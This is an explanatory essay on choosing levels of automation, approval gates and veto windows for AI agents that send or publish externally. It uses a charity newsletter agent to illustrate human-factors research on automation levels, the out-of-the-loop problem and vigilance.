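# Choosing the level of automation for AI agents that publish or act externally

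## Levels of automation and external actions

A level of automation is a setting for how much a machine may do before a person must decide. Engineers who study how people work with machines have used such levels since the 1970s, first for undersea vehicles and later for aircraft and cars. The same choice now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Many of these steps affect only the user, but others are external actions, which affect people or systems beyond the user's own workspace. Examples include publishing a post, sending an email, making a purchase and changing a live database.

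A small charity that runs a food bank might use an agent to help with the monthly newsletter it emails to 4,000 subscribers. The agent has access to the charity's calendar, donation records, photographs, mailing list and email account. On one setting, the agent suggests a few stories, and the communications officer writes up two of them and sends the newsletter. On another, the agent writes the whole issue and holds it until the officer approves. On a third, it schedules the issue for nine the next morning and sends it unless the officer objects before then. On a fourth, it sends the issue immediately and reports afterwards. The software can be identical in all four cases. The settings differ in who picks the lead story, who checks the donation total, and who can stop a mistake before subscribers read it.

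### The ten-level scale

In the mid-twentieth century, engineers mostly asked which jobs suited people and which suited machines. In a list published in 1951, Fitts credited people with judgment and improvisation, and machines with quick responses and smooth, precise force. In the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan calls that list out of date and describes another habit of the period, treating a system as either automated or not. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) offered a graded scale instead in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, particularly how an operator and a computer might share the work of running a vehicle's arms and sensors.

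The original table ran to three pages, and later authors condensed it. Most people now cite the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Here is a paraphrase, with the newsletter agent at each level.

| Level | What the computer does | The newsletter agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The officer plans, writes and sends the issue |
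| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every story the charity could run this month |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shortlists three stories |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Presents one finished draft, which the officer may send |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Sends the draft once the officer clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Sends at nine unless the officer cancels |
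| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | Sends, then reports |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked | Sends, and answers if the officer asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if it decides to | Sends, and reports when it judges a report worthwhile |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring people | Sends, and takes no input |

Up to level 4, the machine produces options and a person carries out any action. At level 5, the machine acts only with a person's consent, which engineers sometimes call management by consent. At level 6, the machine acts after a delay, called the veto window, unless a person stops it during that time. This is usually called management by exception. From level 7 upwards, the machine acts without anyone's consent, and the levels differ only in what people find out afterwards.

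The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important one for external actions, though it looks small in the table, because without a response from the officer, the agent waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. If the officer is ill that day, the newsletter goes out late at level 5 but unread at level 6. From level 7 up, nobody can stop the issue, but the level affects how soon the officer can correct an error. An officer who gets a report at 9:01 can send a correction by ten, while one who has to remember to ask for a report may first hear about the error from a donor.

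Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to pick. Sheridan replies in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the 1978 report never set out to give any. Shneiderman (2020) objected to the scale's single axis, arguing that designers can aim for high automation and high human control together. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard, lists the ten levels and recommends going no higher than level 4 for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. At level 4 the system suggests a preferred option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a human approves.

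The recommendation can matter even for a newsletter, where levels 4 and 5 differ only in who presses the button. At level 4, an officer has to load the draft into the mailing tool by hand, and so sees the recipient list, the subject line and the sender's address. An officer who clicks "approve" on a preview at level 5 could miss these details, because the preview may omit them.

### Four stages of automation

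A single automation level is usually too coarse for a whole agent. Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level for each stage. The ten-level scale mainly describes the last two stages, but automation of the first two can also be "high" or "low".

A sensible charity might automate some of the newsletter agent's work more than the rest. Gathering is highly automated, so the agent reads the calendar, copies the donation figures and pulls photographs from the folder without approval for each look-up. Analysis is also highly automated, and the agent totals the month's donations, compares them with last year's and works out from past issues which stories people open. Choosing is at level 4, because the agent picks a lead story, a recipient list and a sending time but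 proposes them as one draft. Carrying out is at level 5, because the agent sends the newsletter after the officer approves it.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing that also varies the level of automation by action. Its coding agents can read logs and documentation, and edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders, without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory or submitting a workflow to run, even if the user has turned off confirmation of routine commands. A separate "autopilot" setting removes the confirmations. The home directory is restricted because it holds the agent's own configuration, so an agent that could write there without asking might change its own permissions. The charity's equivalent would be an agent with access to the settings page that lists who must approve the newsletter.

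The four-stage model has two complications. First, errors in one stage carry into later ones. If the agent mistakes pledged donations for received ones while gathering information, the officer later sees a sentence about the £48,000 the charity has raised, with no sign of the error. Approval before sending catches the mistake only if the officer checks the records, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save. Second, an early stage can include an external action. An agent that emails a volunteer to ask for a photograph is only gathering information for the newsletter, but the volunteer still receives an email from a machine in the charity's name.

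### How Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens choose a level

Unlike the 1978 scale, the 2000 model is meant to help designers choose a level of automation. A designer picks a provisional level for each stage, revises it after considering its effects on the people involved, then revises it again after testing it against a second set of criteria. Effects on people come first because, as Parasuraman and colleagues write, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They consider four such effects.

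The most obvious effect of the level of automation is on mental workload. An agent at level 5 might replace a day of writing with twenty minutes of reading, whereas an agent at level 2 that lists forty possible stories could easily add work. The level also affects situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on. An officer who used to ring each project for news knew which ones were running late, but may not know after a year of approving drafts. Complacency means monitoring less closely because the machine has been reliable. After eleven good issues in a row, the officer is likely to skim the twelfth. Skills also degrade without practice. If the agent fails two years from now, the charity may have nobody on staff who has put a newsletter together since the agent arrived. Experiments suggest that higher levels do make it harder to take over from failed automation, though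 Jamieson and Skraaning are among those who doubt that such models describe how operators behave in complex real systems.

The secondary criteria are the reliability of the automation, the risks of its decisions and actions, and how easily it fits with the other systems in use. There is a good case for ranking reliability second, because high reliability can weaken human review. If an agent gets 99 issues in 100 right, a charity that looked only at reliability would conclude that approval adds little. If the charity kept the approval step because of the hundredth issue, the officer would almost never find an error and so would have little reason to keep looking hard. Considering the human effects first lets the charity see this problem before it settles on a level of automation.

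Errors also vary in seriousness within a single issue. A misspelt street name does little harm, but a photograph that identifies someone who came to the food bank could do that person real harm. The level should therefore probably attach to the particular action (use this photograph, send to this list) rather than to the agent as a whole. The criteria in the 2000 model have an order but no weights, so a designer who wants to balance ten minutes of an officer's time against a small chance of a serious error needs formulas from elsewhere.

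### Five roles for the user

The ten levels describe what the machine does, whereas *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) focuses on the user's role while an agent works. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. To isolate autonomy, the paper keeps its example agent's model, tools (screen navigation, web browsing, running code, writing documents) and request the same, and changes only the user's role and the controls that come with it. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

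- Operator, level 1. The user does the long-term planning and owns the whole workflow. The agent acts when the user invokes it, and if it volunteers a suggestion it waits for approval before doing anything. The charity's officer writes the newsletter and asks for a better headline.
- Collaborator, level 2. Both sides plan and work, often in parallel. The user can edit the agent's plan and its output directly, hand tasks back and forth, and take over at any moment. The officer writes the appeal while the agent writes up the events.
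- Consultant, level 3. The agent leads, and asks for expertise and preferences as it goes. The user can comment, pause the agent at a step, and request changes or a rerun, but may have no way to edit the output or take control. The agent asks what tone the Christmas issue should have and rewrites when the officer dislikes the result.
- Approver, level 4. The agent contacts the user only about obstacles it cannot clear alone: a failure, a missing password, or a consequential action that needs a signature. The user can list in advance which actions require approval. The agent produces the issue and asks one question, whether to send it.
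- Observer, level 5. The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

The consultant and approver roles are easy to confuse in practice. In Feng and colleagues' example, a level 3 agent (consultant) may ask what the user wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent (approver) has already settled on a casual bulleted document and asks only for a yes or no. The approver therefore sees only one option, late in the process. Feng and colleagues think the approver role suits work with many low-stakes decisions, and they reserve the operator role for high-stakes work that needs expertise. They are wary of level 5 but can imagine it where the material is so complex that users would add errors, or where the agent works in a sealed environment, neither of which applies to a newsletter to 4,000 people.

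These five levels do not match the older ten. At level 5 of the 1978 scale, the machine waits for approval, whereas at level 5 here, the user cannot approve anything. An agent with an approver sits at level 5 of the old scale for the actions on the user's list, and at level 7 or higher for everything else. None of the five roles corresponds to the veto window. A 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, included in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, also has a "consultant" and a "collaborator", but there the terms describe the AI. An AI consultant contributes only when a person calls on it, while a user who is a consultant has handed the lead to the agent. A statement that a product runs "at level 3" is therefore ambiguous unless the scale is named.

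Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can be designed to consult its user before each step, and a weak one can run unattended if its task is small and well defined. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which in practice depends on the agent's tools. An agent that does sums in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has a browser, a mailbox and a bank login but asks its user about everything has low autonomy and high agency.

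This seems right as a point about responsibility, because somebody chose the setting, and the model being "good enough now" does not make the choice for them. It needs a qualification as a description of how deployments go. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) argues that the two dimensions constrain each other in use, because an agent that works with less human correction has to stay within what it can do reliably alone. A stronger model or a narrower set of tools widens the range of workable settings. The charity can still choose level 7 for a poor agent, but the results will be bad.

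Feng and colleagues suggest that a third party, perhaps a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, could check the choice of level by issuing an autonomy certificate. This digital document would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests before granting the certificate. A change of tools or environment could invalidate it. If the charity later gave the newsletter agent a payment card, the developer would have to apply again.

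The tests would add user help in steps. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user, and if it reaches the pass mark, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a user starts answering approval requests, then offers advice, then collaborates, until the agent passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. This method seems to have a serious problem, because an agent that stops for lack of permission and an agent that fails for lack of skill can both need a user and come out at level 4 or lower. The charity would care a great deal which of the two it had bought, and the framework's main purpose was to separate capability from autonomy.

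A certificate would also not measure the user's conduct. Feng and colleagues make a related point about safety tests that check whether an agent can earn money on its own. They say that if a level 4 agent can do this after one simple approval, it carries much the same risk as a level 5 agent, which needs no approval.

### What makes an external action different

A bad draft in the charity's own folder wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, but the same draft sent to 4,000 inboxes is a much more serious problem. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework for agents, says that once agents act, "failures become actions rather than advice". Four features of external actions make these failures more serious than failures inside the workspace.

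External actions may be irreversible. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties of an action that should cap its level of automation: how severe the harm would be, whether anyone can undo it, how little time there is to review the action, whether an independent check on it exists, and whether an adversary can shape the information behind it. The paper ranks reversibility first because being able to undo an action "converts an error into a cost". A charity can spend an hour restoring an old version of a web page, but it cannot unsend an emailed newsletter. If the agent that writes the newsletter also reads messages from the public, a stranger can send one to try to steer what it publishes.

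Safin and Balta add that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself, regardless of who authorised it. A mistaken email stays in recipients' inboxes even if an officer approved it. Their scale of agency therefore separates writes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, from writes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. They recommend "write staging", in which the agent writes to a provisional layer and a later step makes the result official. For the newsletter, this means the agent saves a draft in the mailing tool, and the officer can delete it without consequences.

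Authors disagree about whether sending an email is reversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists sending emails, deleting files and making purchases as irreversible actions that need explicit confirmation. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector agent that sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit, and they class that email as reversible. The designers first considered having an expert approve every dispatch, but they left that step out of the production system once the classifier had become accurate enough. Only low-confidence items now go to a person. Safin and Balta give no error rates for this arrangement, so it is hard to judge how well it works. Their reasoning is plausible, though, because the recipients are colleagues, and a clerk who gets the wrong file can pass it on. A subscriber who gets somebody else's donation history cannot fix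 the mistake that way. "Sending email" is therefore too broad a category to be given a single level of automation, and the recipient matters as much as the action.

External actions also affect people who did not consent to the use of an agent. The officer chose to use one and can weigh its convenience against its faults. The subscribers only signed up for news from a food bank, and the man in the background of the photograph did not agree to any of it. Most scales describe the relationship between a machine and its operator or user, so they leave these people out. A level that suits the officer may be a poor one for the man in the photograph, who bears the harm if the action goes wrong and cannot veto it at any level.

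Many external actions are public or can become public. If a charity sends a newsletter, a subscriber can forward it, and a stranger can copy one of the charity's posts before it is deleted. Deleting the original leaves those copies in place, so even when an action can technically be reversed, its effects may remain.

Finally, an agent acts in someone's name. Readers will attribute the newsletter to the charity, whoever or whatever wrote it, and will hold the charity to its figures and promises, so the officer has a reason to review even harmless text. Officers can use approval both to catch errors in a statement and to take responsibility for it, and the two purposes may require different amounts of checking.

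### Approval gates and how to measure them

An approval gate holds an action until a person, or a program standing in for one, allows it. Level 5 is the simplest form of approval gate. Most working systems mix gates with other arrangements, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, finds three common patterns. The agent may stop before every potentially consequential action, act and then present the result for inspection, or run freely until a risk signal (sensitive data, an irreversible step, low confidence) makes it halt and ask. Inspection afterwards suits edits to a shared document, but it can't serve as a gate for an email to strangers because the email has already been sent.

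Halting on a signal depends heavily on the agent's own judgment. Safin and Balta therefore distinguish escalation, where the agent decides when to stop, from a checkpoint, where it must stop at a fixed step however confident it is. An agent that is confident in a wrong donation total will not escalate, but it will still have to stop at a checkpoint.

Requiring approval for every action can lead to what *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls "approval fatigue", in which users who face too many prompts start to click "approve" by reflex and let nearly everything through unexamined. The paper's remedy is to sort actions by reversibility and impact before a person sees any of them. Fixed rules block the dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and only the rest go to a human. The charity might forbid any export of the mailing list, allow all edits to drafts,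 and ask the officer about sending. This depends on sorting actions well, which Feng and colleagues list as an open question because an agent may not reliably identify which of its actions are consequential.

Two numbers describe how well a gate works. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions it stops, and the false-stop rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Suppose the charity's agent also posts online and answers subscribers, and attempts 1,000 external actions in a year, 20 of which would do harm. A screening program stops 15 of the 20, for a catch rate of 75 percent. It also stops 49 of the 980 harmless actions, for a false-stop rate of 5 percent.

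Even with those figures, 49 of the 64 actions the program stopped, about three in four, were fine, so an officer who reviews the stopped actions will mostly find nothing wrong. According to the FAA chapter, when an event is rare, even a very sensitive warning system can produce mostly false alarms, and people tend to ignore such alarms, mistrust them or turn them off. Tightening the program to catch more of the 20 harmful actions would normally make it stop more harmless ones too.

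Either rate alone can be misleading, because a gate that blocks everything has a catch rate of 100 percent and one that approves everything never stops a harmless action. Neither rate includes the time reviewers spend, which has to be counted separately. The catch rate is also hard to measure, because it requires knowing about the harmful actions that got through. It can't be calculated from a log showing that the officer rejected nine drafts last year, since those nine could be most of the bad drafts or a small fraction of them, and some may have been good.

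The same two rates measure the difference between asking for approval and waiting for an objection. If the officer goes on holiday and nobody covers, a level 5 gate stops every action, harmful or harmless, so both rates rise to 100 percent and the charity publishes nothing. With a veto window, both rates drop to zero and the newsletter goes out on time, even if it contains something harmful.

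## Experiments on people who take over when automation fails

After a year of approving an agent's drafts, the food bank's officer may have to produce an issue alone because the agent has stopped working. Researchers call the difficulty of taking over a task from a machine the out-of-the-loop problem. They have studied it mainly in control rooms, cockpits and laboratory simulations, and they offer several explanations. People who only watch a task take information in passively and retain less of it. They also lose situation awareness, so they do not know what state the task is in when they take over. Over longer periods, their skills fade for lack of practice.

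### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) made the original argument in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is usually left to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails, which Bainbridge thought was harder than the work the machine had taken over.

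An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong.

Knowledge decays too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of operators who had run them by hand, and that the next generation would never learn those skills. A charity that hires its next officer after it starts using the agent could easily have the same problem.

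Operators also keep a running picture of the process in their heads, made up of predictions and decisions about what it will do next. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to act as soon as the automation fails doesn't have that time.

Monitoring an automatic controller is difficult even for an operator who stays attentive when little happens. A company installs the controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when the computer weighs more factors, and does so faster, than a person can. The operator can't check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

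Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The paper also recommends designing automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault can hide it until nobody can recover the situation. Bainbridge adds that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training. The paper bases its argument on other people's studies and doesn't estimate how much worse people perform as automation increases.

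### Two laboratory experiments

Endsley and Kiris tested for the effect in a 1995 experiment. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a decision. After the system failed, participants with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended partly on how much control they had kept before the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, which seems reasonable because laboratory experiments are usually too short for skills to fade much. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* includes the experiment's chart of automation levels before a failure.

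Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, separated the parts of the task more finely. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task that kept changing. The experimenters varied whether the person, the computer or both monitored the displays, generated options, selected one and implemented it. They also made the automation fail several times.

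Automating implementation improved performance most, but only while the system worked. When the system failed, people whom the automation had removed from implementation recovered worse. Automating the selection of options reduced workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Surprisingly, performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either generated them alone.

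Bainbridge mentions an earlier study by Ephrath with a similar result, in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Similar extra work may explain the penalty for joint options. This is a reason to doubt that sharing a task is always a safe compromise between doing it by hand and handing it over.

### The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

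Single experiments continued to disagree, and most were small. Onnasch therefore led a 2014 meta-analysis that pooled 18 of them to test what Wickens, a member of the team, called the lumberjack effect (the taller the tree, the harder it falls). *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes the hypothesis that more automation improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

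The team needed a definition of "more automation" that worked across different experiments, so they used degree of automation, which rises when a machine works at a higher level within one of the four stages or extends to a later stage. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, then ranked them by their results, treating two conditions as tied if the difference between their results was not statistically significant.

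They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts pairs. Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, which makes three pairs of conditions. A pair agrees if the more automated condition also has the higher result, and disagrees if it has the lower one. The version of tau that allows for ties is:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on the result)

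If people do equally well with low and medium automation and better with high, two pairs agree, none disagree and one ties on the result. Tau is then 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about .82. A tau of +1 means that results always rise with automation, −1 means that they always fall, and 0 means that there is no consistent trend.

The team averaged tau across the experiments that had measured each outcome.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | Direction in individual experiments |
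|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +.51 | 12 better, 3 flat, 1 worse |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −.34 | 5 worse, 3 flat or nearly so, 1 better |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | 6 lower, 4 flat, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 lower, 4 flat, 2 higher |

The benefit in normal operation is the best supported of these results. The loss after a breakdown is statistically significant but comes from only nine experiments. The evidence on situation awareness is weaker, and the workload result did not reach the meta-analysis's threshold for significance.

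Tau also ignores the size of an effect. A condition that makes people 2 percent faster scores the same as one that makes them twice as fast, provided both differences are significant. Tau misses patterns that rise and then fall as well. Endsley and Kaber found that people recovered worse when they had no part in implementation, yet their experiment counts as +.03 in the failure average because recovery did not fall steadily from one level to the next.

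Onnasch's team also looked at a smaller set of six experiments, in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The trade-off looked much sharper there, with a tau of +.68 for normal performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. (The six values for normal performance in the team's table average about +.74, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The team suggested that people remember what they have worked out for themselves, so choosing actions keeps them ready to take over. They therefore recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a difficult takeover would be a serious concern.

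The −.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with values of −.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, two of them also worked on the meta-analysis, and one of the experiments studied people who were short of sleep. The average for all nine experiments that measured breakdowns is −.34, but it shrinks to about −.17 without these two. The boundary between analysis and choice is plausible and has some support, but it needs more experiments from other laboratories. Endsley and Kaber's finding that awareness rose when the computer did the selecting counts against it.

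In the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, each increase in automation, even at low levels, seemed to bring some extra risk when the system broke down. This undercuts Endsley and Kiris's suggestion, a popular rule of thumb, that intermediate levels might keep people aware while still improving performance.

### The objection from professional settings

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), object that most of the people in these experiments were students. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and one of these gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Across the four, results for performance during normal operation ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Only one, which tested air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no trend.

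Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts came from long experience with realistic simulators. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) lists studies going back to 1997. They believe that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that results from a task a student can learn in a few hours therefore will not predict what happens in a nuclear control room.

They also point to industries that tried automation levels and gave them up. According to a 2013 report by a US aviation working group, several airlines began with rigid definitions of levels for their pilots. The airlines learned from experience that automation use didn't fit a single series of levels, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off separately and in many combinations. They then let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker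 asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

These examples are good evidence against giving a whole system a single automation level. They are less relevant to the out-of-the-loop problem, since a pilot can lose track of the aircraft's speed whether or not the airline's manual contains a scale of automation levels.

Jamieson and Skraaning were answering Kaber, who acknowledged that the results conflicted and that the models might not describe how operators behave in complex systems, but wanted to refine the levels because designers had nothing better. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, still held this position and called for descriptions of how people respond to each level, to support more detailed design frameworks. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, thought that simplifying some parts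 of the trade-off model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would fix a model whose basic concepts might be wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, using a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and licensed operating crews. A computerised system helped the crews carry out procedures, and the experiment compared a manual condition with three degrees of automation. In each scenario, a crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief valves, and one valve stuck open. The crew could close off the leak with a second valve. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the stuck valve relevant again while other problems were building up.

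More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with the fault or change their workload. Their situation awareness went up, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. An aid that helps people manage faults might well improve how they handle a faulty valve, but that is weak evidence of what they do when the aid itself disappears or gives bad advice. Awareness was measured by asking crews after each scenario which plant readings had been important. A crew could answer correctly without having known at the time whether the valve was open. The study had only eight crews and no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the fault. The crews also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. Wickens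 and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis had lacked real operators in complex settings, and called the question open.

In *The Harder They Fall*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) stood by their conclusions. They added data from two more scenarios to address the small sample, and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. After Endsley criticised the study on similar grounds, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) defended the awareness measure. They argued that the valve fault recurred throughout each scenario, so crews had to keep thinking about it and were not just recalling an isolated event. They also warned that unfamiliarity with the new system could explain the crews' own reports.

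The larger dataset largely resolves the complaint about sample size. The complaint about which part failed still stands, and it matters a great deal for agents because supervisors usually have to worry about the agent's own failures. The simulator study is good evidence that automation need not worsen how professional crews handle a fault outside the automation. It is much weaker evidence about how an officer would respond when the assistant has just produced a false donation total.

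### Supervising an agent that sends or publishes

*AI and the ironies of automation*, a series of blog posts, applies Bainbridge's paper to office work in which agents act and a person monitors them, ready to intervene if something goes wrong. External actions are often complete before the person can intervene. A nuclear crew can still close a valve after the fault appears, and participants in the navigation task still had a route to choose, but the officer has no task left to take over once the agent has emailed the newsletter to 4,000 people.

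The figure of −.34 therefore applies most directly to the day the agent is unavailable and the officer has to write the issue by hand, and it does not measure the charity's main fear. It may also apply, more loosely, to correcting an email that has already gone out. To send a correction, the officer needs to know what the email said, who received it and what the correct number was. An officer who has lost touch with the charity's projects will take longer to find this out, and more subscribers will open the email in the meantime.

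Bainbridge's advice about very fast failures fits an irreversible action better. If a plant can fail within seconds, nobody has time to take control, so it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For an agent, this means preventing the error before it acts, either by holding the email for approval or by having the mailing tool reject any list the officer has not authorised.

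An approver has one advantage over a plant operator: the draft doesn't change during the review. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time. An officer with a draft waiting at level 5 can open the donation records and rebuild the picture that a control room operator would need to have in mind already. A veto window, particularly a short one, removes some of that advantage. Extra time helps only if the officer uses it to check the draft. Bainbridge noted that plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, an officer could easily tick a box marked "I have checked the figures" without checking them.

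Even with an approval gate, the agent crosses the proposed boundary between analysis and choice, because it has already made the choices in the finished draft that the officer approves. Moving from level 6 back to level 5 gives the officer more power to stop a mistake, but the agent still does the choosing. The charity could return that choice to the officer by having the agent gather the figures and event reports and letting the officer pick the stories. Few experiments support the boundary, so this is worth trying where it takes a few extra minutes, but the evidence is too weak to justify hours of extra work. Endsley and Kaber's result is a reason to be careful about having the officer and the agent draw up the list of stories together, although a newsletter is a much slower task than the one they studied.

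The objection about students is probably weaker for AI agents than for power stations. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may support predictions about simple work environments. Approving a newsletter is closer to a simple laboratory task than to running a reactor, and most people who supervise an agent have had nothing like a licensed operator's training. But the student results are a poor guide for an agent that changes a hospital's live database.

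A bigger gap is that the experiments tested a different kind of failure. In those behind the −.34, the automation broke down completely, so people had to do the task by hand. An agent that counts pledged donations as received ones keeps running and produces a tidy draft. Skraaning and Jamieson count cases where working automation acts on bad data as systemic failures, and they cite a review of automated driving experiments in which only two studies had used systemic failures of any kind. Bainbridge's rule that automatic systems should fail obviously is hard to apply when the failure is a wrong number in a fluent paragraph, but a developer can help by making the agent show the record behind each figure.

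Loss of skill is the easiest of these problems to act on. Bainbridge suggested a short spell of manual control in each shift. The equivalent here would be for the officer to write perhaps one issue in six without the agent. This would take about two days a year if an issue takes a day to write, and the charity would still have somebody who can produce a newsletter when the agent can't.

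## Experiments on people who watch for rare errors

An approval gate works only if the reviewer notices the occasional bad draft among many good ones. Psychologists began to study this kind of watching during the Second World War. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Norman Mackworth took on a commission in 1943 to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar.

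### The clock test

Mackworth built a clock face with one pointer that moved in small jumps, about one a second. The pointer made occasional double jumps at irregular intervals, and the person watching had to press a button after each one. Sessions usually lasted two hours. Detection fell by about 10 to 15 percent within the first 30 minutes. Psychologists call this decline over time the vigilance decrement.

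Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a memo telling the food bank's communications officer to read drafts carefully probably won't help much.

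Detection can decline sooner when the work is demanding. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes. Their hit rate dropped by only 2 percent at first, but the decline sped up as the shift went on.

*Psychophysiological investigation of vigilance decrement* (Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues, 2008) compares two main explanations for the vigilance decrement. One is underload, in which people have too little to do, so they become less alert and their attention drifts. The other is depletion, in which watching is hard work and people can't sustain the effort. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviewed behavioural, neural and questionnaire evidence and favoured depletion. People found vigilance tasks distressing,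 and more so when the tasks were harder, which one would not expect if the problem were simply having too little to do.

The question isn't settled. Helton and Russell (2015) note that some researchers have tried to combine the two accounts, and Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all the results. They also describe a simpler explanation, in which people at first overestimate how often a signal will appear, then respond less often as they learn how rare it is. An analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this idea. It would fit an officer who reads every line in the agent's first month but only skims by the sixth.

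### Missing things because they are rare

The clock test is an imperfect model of approving drafts, because a double jump disappears in a moment while a draft stays on the screen until the officer decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for radiologists and baggage screeners, who can examine an image for as long as they like. The vigilance decrement probably matters more for someone who follows an agent's live activity log or watches actions pass through short veto windows.

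Approvers have a different problem, the prevalence effect. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a session. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this with an artificial baggage-screening task. Volunteers missed about 7 percent of the targets when half the bags contained one, and about 30 percent when one bag in a hundred did.

The effect seems to get worse at still lower rates. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. People also seem to track the frequency of each kind of item separately. An officer who often finds misspelt names could therefore still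 often miss a photograph that identifies someone who came to the food bank.

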